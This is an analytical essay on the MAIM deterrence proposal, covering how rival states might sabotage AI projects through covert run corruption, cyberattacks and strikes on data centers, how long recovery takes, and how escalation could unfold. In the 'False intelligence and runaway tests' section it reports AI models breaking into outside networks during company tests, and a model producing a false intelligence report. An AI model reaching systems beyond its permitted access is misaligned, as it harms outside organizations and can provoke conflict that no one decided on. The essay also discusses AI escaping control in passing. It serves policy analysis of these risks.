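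Covert degradation ruins work in progress, but developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Abecassis points out in an essay for MIRI that developers can return to the last good checkpoint even if they notice the damage late, and that they track a model's performance closely enough to have a fair chance of noticing early. The loss is roughly the training time since the last clean checkpoint plus the time it takes to find the fault. If hackers spoil a run for three weeks before anyone notices, and engineers need two more weeks to find the fault, the project loses about five weeks.

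A saboteur can choose a subtler fault that takes longer to find, but subtler faults usually do less harm. Steady interference could still add up. If sabotage slowed a project by a fifth, 24 months of remaining work would take 30, which matches Delaney's six months without any single major success. But the saboteurs would have to keep this up for two and a half years against engineers who were learning what to look for.

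The larger effect may be on trust. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work, which would have to be the source of any decisive advantage. The developer would have to show that the model was clean, which is hard, or retrain it with data and code that the government trusted. That could take longer than repairing an ordinary spoiled run. A false claim would take China little effort, but American officials would presumably stop believing such claims if they heard them often.

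### Breaking machines with software

An overt cyberattack on power or cooling stops the machines. If nothing breaks, the project can resume once engineers have restored the supply and shut the intruders out, probably within days or weeks. To cause a longer delay, the attacker has to wreck equipment.

The best-known attempt is Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Abecassis says it damaged 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, which fits the usual estimate of about 1,000 out of 9,000.

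Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. American officials reportedly believed that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Natanz kept enriching uranium throughout and that Iran soon replaced the broken centrifuges. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran would have installed otherwise, or how much time its engineers lost trying to explain the failures.

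AI chips may be harder to destroy this way. Abecassis expects the hardware to differ from site to site and to belong to different organizations, and operators who noticed an attack could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. This describes a country's whole stock of chips better than it describes one giant training cluster, which has huge numbers of identical chips under one operator and is rather like Natanz. But the wider record also suggests modest effects, since even wars involving the states with the best cyber capabilities have produced few cyberattacks with a very large impact, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

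### Data centers in the Gulf war

Missile and drone attacks on data centers were largely hypothetical when the MAIM proposal appeared. But in March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed close enough to a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, to damage it. According to Fortune (2026), AWS described structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires.

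Estimates of the recovery time kept growing. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted the company's first warning of a "prolonged" recovery. By the spring, AWS expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. After six months, the Bahrain region was effectively offline and AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centers meant to fail independently of each other), Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, described the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that the company was replacing the damaged equipment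 but would not say when it would finish.

It is unclear how much of this damage dates from March, because Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been down for months. Tom's Hardware later reported the missile strike as fact.

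The attacks put Amazon data centers out of use for more than half a year, but most customers recovered much sooner by restoring backups, or copying data they could still reach, and moving to other Amazon regions. Customers who had relied on duplicates nearby fared worse. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that standard redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at the same time.

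An AI project would probably fare better than Amazon's buildings but worse than its customers. The project's weights are a file, and a copy on another continent would survive a missile strike on the data center. Amazon's customers could move to ordinary servers elsewhere, but a frontier training run may need its owner's largest cluster, and there may not be another that size available. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

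Recovery could also be faster in a race for superintelligence. Amazon had little incentive to hurry expensive equipment back into a war zone, but a government in such a race would have a very strong one. Data centers in Texas or Inner Mongolia would probably also be harder to attack with drones than the Gulf sites, which were commercial facilities in small countries within easy range of Iran.

### Strikes on nuclear programs

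The record of strikes on nuclear programs is longer, but historians still dispute how much delay they caused. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it and instead began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some historians think the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by years. Others think the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the raid led Iraq, until then hesitant, to commit to building a bomb.

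Iran has been a much bigger test. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but nobody had inspected, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing resumed in February 2026.

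Analysts disagree widely about how far the attacks set back Iran's nuclear program. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) estimated a delay of three to five years. Less than two months later, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for as many as ten bombs after further processing. The Hebrew version quoted experts who thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding an industry takes years, but a state that still has its stockpile may not need the whole industry to make one weapon.

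Model weights are the closest thing an AI project has to that stockpile. Both store the results of work done by a large industrial plant, and both can outlast the plant. Weights are far harder to eliminate, because anyone with access can copy the file to a hundred places, while Iran has only one lot of uranium. Algorithms are harder still, since researchers carry the ideas in their heads. But an AI project is more fragile in another respect, because today's weights are not a superintelligence, while Iran's uranium may already be enough for a bomb. Without its data centers, a project can't train its model further or run artificial researchers.

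The strikes on Iran also made its nuclear program harder to monitor. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, last estimated the uranium stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the June 2025 war began. The agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed that month, and that the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes a newer worry about Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

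If the victims of maiming attacks behaved in the same way, a successful attack would lower $d$, the chance of detecting the next bid. The calculation of repeated bids above assumed that every bid faced the same odds of sabotage. Iraq and Iran suggest that later bids are less likely to be sabotaged, because a government whose project has been bombed will try to hide the next one.

### Replacing the chips

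How long a project takes to make up for lost chips depends mostly on how fast new ones arrive. Suppose its stock doubles every $T$ months, an attack destroys a share $\phi$ of that stock, and deliveries continue as before. If the project needs $K$ times as many chips as it had before the attack, the attack delays it by

$T \log_2(1 + \phi/K)$.

*Superintelligence Strategy* reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for most of the past decade, so 12 months is a reasonable guess for $T$. The first row of the table uses Stuxnet's 11%.

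| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if the old stock was enough | Delay if the project needs four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 3.5 months |

Even losing every chip would delay a project by only a year, because at this rate of growth the next year's deliveries would equal the existing stock. To cause Delaney's six-month delay, an attacker would have to destroy 41% of the chips of a project that already had all the chips it needed. An attack causes the longest delay late in a bid, when the project has nearly all the hardware it needs, but the attacker then has the least time to try again if the attack fails.

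These figures could be too low, because new chips are useless without powered buildings, and the Gulf shows that buildings can take longer than six months. They could also be too high, because an American government in a hurry could take over chips that were serving ordinary customers and resume training as soon as it had connected them.

Pressure on the chip supply has the opposite pattern. It leaves every installed chip running, so it doesn't slow a project that already has enough, but a project that needs more loses a month for every month that deliveries stop. Export controls, which deny a rival advanced chips or the machines for making them, are the peaceful version and the only measure of this general kind that Abecassis sees in use today. The more violent version is sabotage of the chip factories, many of the most important of which are in Taiwan. Recovery would be slow in both cases,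 because an advanced chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well. Supply pressure is therefore a poor way to stop a project that is close to AGI, but it may be the most lasting way to delay one that is still years away.

Better algorithms shorten all these delays. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI also advances through improvements in algorithms and hardware that don't depend on big clusters in known places. With enough of these improvements, developers could eventually pass today's frontier without large data centers, so sabotage can slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. If the number of chips needed for a given result halved every year, a project that had lost half its chips could get the same results as before after a year, without replacing any. Recovery would be slower in practice, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

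The only attack that Delaney thinks would cause a delay of years is detonating a few nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics across much of the country, including AI data centers. This would be a nuclear attack on the whole economy that also happened to sabotage an AI project.

### Can a project be protected?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state can't realistically protect an AGI project from sabotage. Hypersonic missiles can reach any data center above ground. Burying one would push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and add years of construction. A buried data center would also be hard to cool and nearly impossible to expand if the project turned out to need ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival would have years to sabotage the construction.

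A determined superpower could afford to bury its data centers in rock. The price of several hundred billion dollars sounded prohibitive in early 2025, but Amazon alone committed to spending $220 billion in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure. Construction time is a stronger objection. If an ordinary data center takes 18 months to build, a buried one that takes three to five times as long would need 4.5 to 7.5 years. A government that expects the race to be over by then would do better to spend the money on chips. Rock also stops only missiles, and a buried data center would still have to bring in power and release heat, which leaves something on the surface to attack.

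The UAE is considering partial protection for its AI data centers. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt campus of about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi, built in partnership with American companies. After the Iranian attacks, officials began redesigning it as a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains, and adding interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is to go ahead at its current site with some protection against air attack. Nobody has said publicly what the changes will cost or how long they will take, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned.

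These measures are meant to protect the campus from Iran, but they would make it harder for anyone to hit, including China. Data centers may be hardened for reasons unrelated to a bid to reach AGI first, which would complicate any understanding between the superpowers to leave their projects exposed. The episode also shows how hard it is to hide a site. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video mapping the cluster's location, which was not then public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

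Dispersal protects well against missiles at modest cost. If a project runs on one site, destroying that site stops it. If the project is spread evenly over ten sites and can carry on with whatever is left, destroying three removes 30% of its chips and delays it by four and a half months, by the formula above. But training a single model across distant sites is difficult because they have to exchange a great deal of data. More sites also mean more links to cut, more staff to bribe and more systems to break into, so dispersal may make the project more vulnerable to other kinds of sabotage.

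Delaney judges that computing power is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. Delaney accepts that the United States might keep racing in hardened or distributed facilities, but expects the change to use up time and money while China catches up. The threat of sabotage could therefore delay the leader without an attack. This depends on the leader starting the change late, because a government that dispersed its facilities from the beginning would lose less time and money.

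### Hackers with better AI

American laboratories' security is probably still too weak to keep out a major power. In late 2025, Delaney thought they probably couldn't stop China from following their technical work. Delaney's list of policies for people who favor MAIM includes stopping short of "cybersecurity level 5", the grade of protection meant to withstand the most capable states. An intruder who can read a laboratory's files can't necessarily alter a training run unnoticed, but gaining access is the harder step.

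AI could increase or reduce the delay that sabotage causes. *Superintelligence Strategy* says attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Against racing to AGI* expects frontier projects to become more resistant to sabotage, because they could use large numbers of AI systems to fix bugs and AI surveillance to catch insiders and intruders.

Both could be right, because they concern different targets. A laboratory controls its own code and can repair a flaw within hours of finding it, while a power company often runs old equipment that it can't easily take offline to update. AI that finds flaws quickly should therefore make it harder to tamper with a training run in secret and easier to cut off the electricity. That would weaken MAIM, because its most believable threats are the covert ones.

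The delay also depends heavily on who has the better AI. A developer in the lead can use its unreleased models to search its own systems for weaknesses before a rival has anything comparable. MAIM relies on the lagging state to break in when the leader's AI is furthest ahead. The laggard could gain access early and wait, but it couldn't be sure that the access would survive a search by a much more capable system. In 2026, with Chinese models only some months behind, a well-prepared saboteur probably still has the advantage. That advantage seems least likely to last during an intelligence recursion.

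### Slowing both sides

The tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, in which sabotage slowed both sides and stopped neither, fit this picture but are weak evidence for it. A game can show whether people playing governments choose to sabotage each other, but not how long a ruined training run takes to repair, because the organizers and players have to decide that themselves. If they assume that sabotage only causes delays, the game will produce only delays. The AWS data centers and Iran's centrifuges are better evidence of how long repairs take, even though neither was an AI project.

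Slowing both sides by the same proportion widens the gap between their finish dates. Suppose the leader has 24 months of work left and its rival has 30. If sabotage cuts both projects' pace by a fifth, they finish after 30 and 37.5 months, so the leader's margin grows from six months to seven and a half. For the two to finish together, sabotage would have to cut the leader's pace by more than a third while cutting the rival's by a fifth. Equal sabotage can still give both sides more time for safety research or negotiation, which may be very valuable.

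The same loss of chips would also probably delay China longer than the United States. If the United States has five times as many chips as China, a loss equal to a tenth of the American stock would be half of the Chinese one. If the American stock doubles every year, the United States could replace that loss in less than two months. If export controls mean that China's stock doubles only every two years, China would need 14 months. These numbers are invented, but the direction is probably right, since Delaney also treats computing power as China's main handicap. China would therefore have to destroy many more chips than the United States to cause the same delay. So the threat from the state that is behind to the state that is ahead, which MAIM depends on most, is the weaker one.

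Other differences favor China. Its laboratories are harder to penetrate than American ones, if Arnold's account is correct. A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese researchers toward methods that need fewer of them, which would give an attacker fewer targets. American companies have put some of their computing abroad, in places like the Gulf, where an enemy can attack it without striking American territory. The Taiwanese chip factories that American developers rely on are much closer to China than to the United States. Broadly, the United States seems more exposed to spies and to a break in its chip supply, while China would find it harder to replace lost hardware.

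Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Russia also has little frontier AI of its own to sabotage in return, so the United States would have to deter such an attack by threatening something else.

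## Whether states would strike, and how a strike could escalate

Even if Chinese intelligence found an American bid for AGI in time, and Chinese hackers could delay it long enough to matter, Beijing would still have to decide whether to attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The earlier calculation represented this danger as $e$, the expected harm from escalation. Most of that harm depends on how the victim responds, so a government that threatens sabotage has to convince its rival that it would accept the consequences.

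### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney suspect that the victim could deter the sabotage. They point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of American nuclear policy. According to the review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", but these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on its people or infrastructure. They take this to cover a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

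The review's wording keeps a nuclear response possible without promising one. Wrecking a single data center would be far less serious than attacking the American population, and a president who responded with nuclear weapons would invite nuclear retaliation. The American threat is therefore also hard to believe, but even a small chance that it would be carried out can deter an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders thought nuclear war would be ten times as bad for China as losing the race. A maiming attack with a 60% chance of success would then be worthwhile only if the chance of its leading to nuclear war were below 6%. If they thought nuclear war only twice as bad as losing, they could accept a risk of up to 30%. A stronger belief that the first to AGI wins therefore makes the threat of sabotage more credible, because losing the race seems closer to being as bad as nuclear war.

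Washington may find it easier to threaten Beijing than the reverse. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so an American attack on a Chinese data center carries less nuclear risk in principle, although American planners might not trust the pledge in a crisis. Distance may also make a Chinese strike riskier. Iran could reach data centers in the Gulf with drones, but China would probably need long-range missiles to hit one in Texas, and American officers couldn't be sure that an approaching missile wasn't carrying a nuclear warhead.

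In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He is probably right that destroying a whole AI industry would require them. But an attacker who wants to stop a single bid for AGI may need to hit far fewer targets, because computing power is, according to Delaney, very centralized at present. Mazarr's objection will become stronger if developers spread their projects over more sites.

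Most precedents for attacking a rival's weapons program involve weaker targets. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor. China may be a closer precedent. American officials considered attacking its nuclear program in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

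Hendrycks and Khoja answer that training a model will stop looking harmless. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for dominance, which a rival could treat as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to catch up with strategic realities. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, as they note, but atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone built a doctrine around them. If a government attacks a data center in the next few years, most of the world may still regard training a model as ordinary business. The government would also have to justify the attack with evidence from spies, much of which it couldn't publish.

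Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the future of AI, governments that fall behind sometimes turn to military action against the leader. But the players don't face the consequences of a real nuclear war, so the game is better evidence that people consider a strike than that a real government would carry one out.

### Why smaller steps are easier to believe

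MAIM's escalation ladder partly addresses this problem. It relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute, but it can take a step that carries a small risk of one, and its opponent then has to share that risk or back down.

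Suppose again that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing the race, and that a covert attack has a 20% chance of stopping the bid and a 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war. The attack's expected benefit is four times its expected harm, so the threat to carry it out is credible. If the attacker tried a dozen times, it would have a 93% chance of at least one success, and the total risk of nuclear war would be just under 6%. A missile strike with the same total risk but only a 60% chance of success would barely be worth attempting.

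This comparison makes the ladder look better than it is because it treats the dozen attacks as independent. In practice, after the first few attacks, engineers would close some of the holes and the victim would become angrier. Still, another advantage of the low rungs is that states already operate there. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI systems and prepare ways to disrupt them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low.

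That makes the first steps very believable, but they reveal much less about whether a national leader would approve the later ones. The attacks that states are most willing to make also tend to cause the shortest delays. A determined government may absorb a few spoiled training runs and continue, leaving the saboteur to choose between escalating and giving up. If the government expects the saboteur to give up, mild sabotage is a nuisance and not much of a warning.

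The two sides also have to understand the warning in the same way. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a private crisis simulation he helped run between American and Chinese teams. The American players meant to show restraint, but the Chinese players concluded that the Americans were preparing to fight. Sabotage would probably be harder to interpret than the moves in that exercise. Malware in a power station could be a warning about the data center next door or preparation for blacking out a region at the start of a war over Taiwan.

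Covert access is also dangerous because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, a state that does not know its rival has compromised its systems might enter a confrontation overestimating its chances. The rival could correct this mistake by revealing its access, but would then probably lose that access.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain. They argue that AI sabotage lacks some of these conditions and may lack the rest. The conditions fall into four groups.

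| Conditions | Nuclear attack | AI development and sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line and visible warning | A launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it in time to react | Progress is gradual, and a state may hide it |
| Knowing whom to hit, and hitting back successfully | The attacker is obvious, and the victim's weapons survive and get through | An attack may be hard to trace, and a counterattack may fail |
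| Control over the weapon | Warheads do nothing until someone uses them | An AI system may act without orders |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows that the other would retaliate | Few officials yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preemption, so it does not require retaliation or attribution. This reply addresses the survival of retaliatory forces well, but the other conditions less well.

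A state that strikes preventively needs a clear red line and good visibility even more than one that retaliates, because it is acting on a forecast. In both cases, the attack also has to work.

MAIM requires the attacker to believe that the victim won't retaliate too severely after a strike, though it doesn't require the attacker to be able to retaliate itself. Hiding its identity may help the attacker avoid retaliation, but the victim can't bargain with an attacker it can't identify, and it may punish the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style and patterns of communication, which would make it easier to trick the victim into blaming that nation.

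The possibility of losing control of AI partly helps MAIM, because it makes the threat of sabotage more believable. A state can tolerate a rival's nuclear arsenal for decades because the warheads are safe to store, but an AI system that might escape gives even a distant country a reason to intervene.

Neither side of this exchange thinks MAIM is as stable as MAD. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that several real differences make MAD "a much more stable mutual vulnerability", but argues that the essay overstates the difficulties. Mazarr thinks the comparison is backwards. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could launch a successful first strike and both could be sure of retaliating, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy.

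### The hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection, which Mazarr repeats in his later essay, is that MAIM would be unstable even if both governments took it seriously. Neither government could know when the other's AI had reached the critical moment, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent an attack. The two countries could end up in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

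This resembles what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other thinks the same.

A small initial fear of attack can grow until both governments strike. Suppose each government might be any of ten kinds, all equally likely as far as the other can tell. The most aggressive kind always strikes. The next strikes if it sees at least a 10% chance that the other side will, the next needs a 20% chance, and so on up to 90%. The most aggressive kind alone creates a 10% chance of attack, which makes the second kind strike. That raises the chance to 20%, which makes the third strike, and the process continues until all ten do, although nine of them would have waited if they had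 been sure that the other side would wait. But if the fourth kind needed a 40% chance instead of 30%, the process would stop with three kinds striking, so slightly more patience in one kind can keep the others from striking too.

Striking first gives less protection under MAIM than in Schelling's case of the householder and the burglar. A dead burglar can't shoot back, but a country that loses its data centers still has its hackers, missiles and submarines, and can sabotage its attacker's project in return. This weakens the ordinary motive for a surprise attack. Each side has to fear instead that the other will reach AGI without warning. China would want to strike before the United States became too powerful to attack, and the United States would want to reach AGI before China struck. American officials might therefore rush and hide the work, which Chinese officials would take as confirmation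 of their fears.

Cyberattacks also create a "use it or lose it" problem. Hackers who have spent two years getting into a laboratory's network could lose their access overnight if its engineers found the flaw they used. A state that expects to lose access has a reason to attack now, even if it has only weak evidence that its rival is making a bid for AGI.

The leader could respond to the threat of sabotage by skipping safety tests to shorten the period in which it is exposed. The Lowy Institute essay on the nuclear analogy describes a similar move, which it calls "preemption", in which a state launches an unfinished and unsafe AGI so that its rival can't deploy first. The threat of sabotage could then increase the danger of losing control of AI, which is one of the dangers MAIM is meant to reduce.

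How quickly an alarmed state would attack depends on what it could learn by waiting. In the earlier calculations, an attack works 60% of the time, losing the race does 8 units of harm, and escalation does 2. If the state's analysts are 80% sure they have found a bid, attacking immediately is worth 1.84 on average. If another month of spying would settle the question, waiting is worth up to 2.24, because the state avoids attacking a harmless project. Waiting is therefore better unless a real bid has more than about an 18% chance of moving beyond the reach of an attack during that month. If the analysts are only 49% sure, that threshold rises to 74%.

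So a state with time to learn more should usually wait, even when it is frightened. But another month might resolve very little uncertainty. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and much remained uncertain. If a state would learn nothing by waiting and its evidence already justifies an attack, even a small chance that the rival will finish first is a reason to attack at once.

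The other half of the argument, that a country that finishes becomes immune, depends on superintelligence producing a decisive advantage quickly. Mazarr himself now doubts that it will. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. James Fearon also doubts the military advantage, arguing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Mazarr and Fearon are right, no country would suddenly become immune, and states would have much less reason to be ready to strike at short notice.

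But leaders act on what they believe, as Mazarr acknowledges, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The instability argument is therefore strongest when both governments believe that the first to AGI wins. Mazarr doesn't think they both believe this yet. He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which no moment of defeat is approaching.

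### Is the danger MAIM's fault?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for both premature attacks and poor visibility. They think MAIM's talks, inspections and agreed escalation ladder would make the race less chaotic.

The motive for sabotage comes largely from the race. A Chinese official who expects American superintelligence to end China's independence could think of attacking a data center without reading a Center for AI Safety paper. But policy can make the attack easier or harder, and under MAIM states would keep it fairly easy by leaving their projects exposed. This discourages bids for AI dominance, but it also means a state needs less evidence to justify an attack, even if the project it attacks turns out to be innocent. With the figures used for false alarms, an attacker whose sabotage works 60% of the time must be at least 42% sure that it has found a bid for dominance. If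 its sabotage works 90% of the time, it needs to be only 28% sure.

Deterrence under MAIM also requires governments to make their readiness to attack well known. But once a leader has publicly threatened sabotage, waiting for better evidence after an ambiguous alarm may make that leader look weak.

Whether MAIM reduces the overall danger therefore depends on which parts of it governments adopt. Combining the threats with inspections and talks could well make both countries safer than they would be in an unmanaged race. But exposed data centers and public threats are easier to arrange than inspections, and without inspections they could make both countries more likely to fight by mistake.

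### False intelligence and runaway tests

An incident in the spring of 2026 made such mistakes easier to imagine. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts the incident from CNN's reporting.

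Biddle stresses that the model was under direct human supervision, so a rule requiring human involvement in military decisions involving AI, like the one Trump and Xi have agreed on, might not have prevented the episode. A similar error about an AI project could be harder to catch. A navy can follow a ship and eventually look inside it, but a minister who reads that an American data center has begun an intelligence recursion has few independent ways to check.

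The other incidents began inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other organizations' networks during internal tests. In one case, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, reported a cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that two of its models were responsible. In another, an OpenAI model hacked into Australian government servers in June. The news broke in September, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that this raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without any political decision.

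Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is a company. If the model had instead entered the network of a leading Chinese laboratory, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the intrusion to an American AI company and wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered it. Good attribution wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it identifies whose system did the damage, not whether anyone intended it. The United States could truthfully explain that the model had acted by itself during a test, but China might not believe this, because a saboteur would give the same explanation.

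RAND has explored a related problem in "Robot Insurgency", an exercise it ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack by rogue AI. RAND found that their key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack. In a real crisis, advisers might have to decide before they knew. OpenAI took days to identify itself in the Hugging Face case, and a government that believed a maiming attack was under way might not wait that long.

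MAIM could make such accidents more or less dangerous. A government that has spent years expecting sabotage will be quicker to suspect it. But if both sides have agreed that an intrusion into a laboratory is a low level of escalation, they may at least not mistake it for the start of a general war. The incident channel that the two governments set up in September 2026 could also help, if American officials learn of an accident early enough to report it and Chinese officials believe them.

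### Would Washington or Beijing yield?

Deterrence under MAIM works only if the victim, or intended victim, prefers holding back to escalating. Delaney put the chance that the United States would hold back at about 60%. The case for yielding is that war between nuclear powers would be so harmful that almost any settlement would be better. Wildeford and Delaney add that antiwar feeling might push an American president toward a settlement, perhaps even a bad one.

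They also see strong pressure against a deal. Political opponents could call negotiating under threat of sabotage weak, or a surrender to blackmail, and this might prevent a deal that was in America's interest. By yielding, the United States would also give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. China might object because a freeze would leave it behind the United States.

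The belief that the first to AGI wins seems to make countries resist harder. RAND reports that in its "Two Moonshots" exercise, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. The belief can strengthen deterrence by making a threat to attack more believable, but it also makes a victim less likely to back down after an attack.

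Wildeford and Delaney describe how Washington might refuse to yield. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its data centers, and hide the state of its AI so that China wouldn't know where or when to strike. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an agreed ladder. In the calculation, retaliation raises $e$ and hardening lowers the chance that sabotage works. But if China attacked anyway, an American president would have to choose between a war over a data center and a very public retreat. Hiding the project would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

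A government can yield more easily when it suspects covert sabotage, because it can blame a technical fault and slow down without public humiliation. During the Korean War, American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting their aircraft but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have created pressure for a wider war. The Cuban missile crisis ended with an American concession over missiles in Turkey that also stayed secret for years. After an explosion at a data center in Texas, the American government would have much less room to back down quietly.

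China has also shown restraint after an attack. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said the bombing was a targeting error, but many Chinese officials didn't believe it. China suspended some talks and allowed angry protests, but didn't retaliate militarily. But China was much weaker then, and the bombing didn't threaten its future as a great power.

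Whether a government backs down under threat of sabotage may depend more on how close it is to AGI than on its leaders' temperament. A government at the start of a long project loses fairly little by giving it up, while one that expects to finish in two months may prefer to accept an attack and continue. Threats are therefore most likely to work early, when the rival is least sure that the government is trying to build AGI first. By the time the rival has convincing evidence, the government has the most to gain by continuing.

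All this assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits with some care. Nonzero criticizes American foreign policy experts for "rational actorism", a naive faith in human rationality, and cites a report in which a senior administration official described Trump as being in "revenge mode". One leader's mood can matter a good deal when states threaten each other. Ross Gruetzemacher, who co-created *Intelligence Rising*, told Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Threats of sabotage may therefore stop deterring the United States when a new president takes office.

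### Russia and other states

Russia could still feel threatened by a standoff that satisfied both Washington and Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney observed that Russia has little frontier AI to lose to retaliation. It also has an enormous nuclear arsenal. It would therefore have a strong reason to fear an American or Chinese superintelligence, and less reason than either country to respect limits on sabotage.

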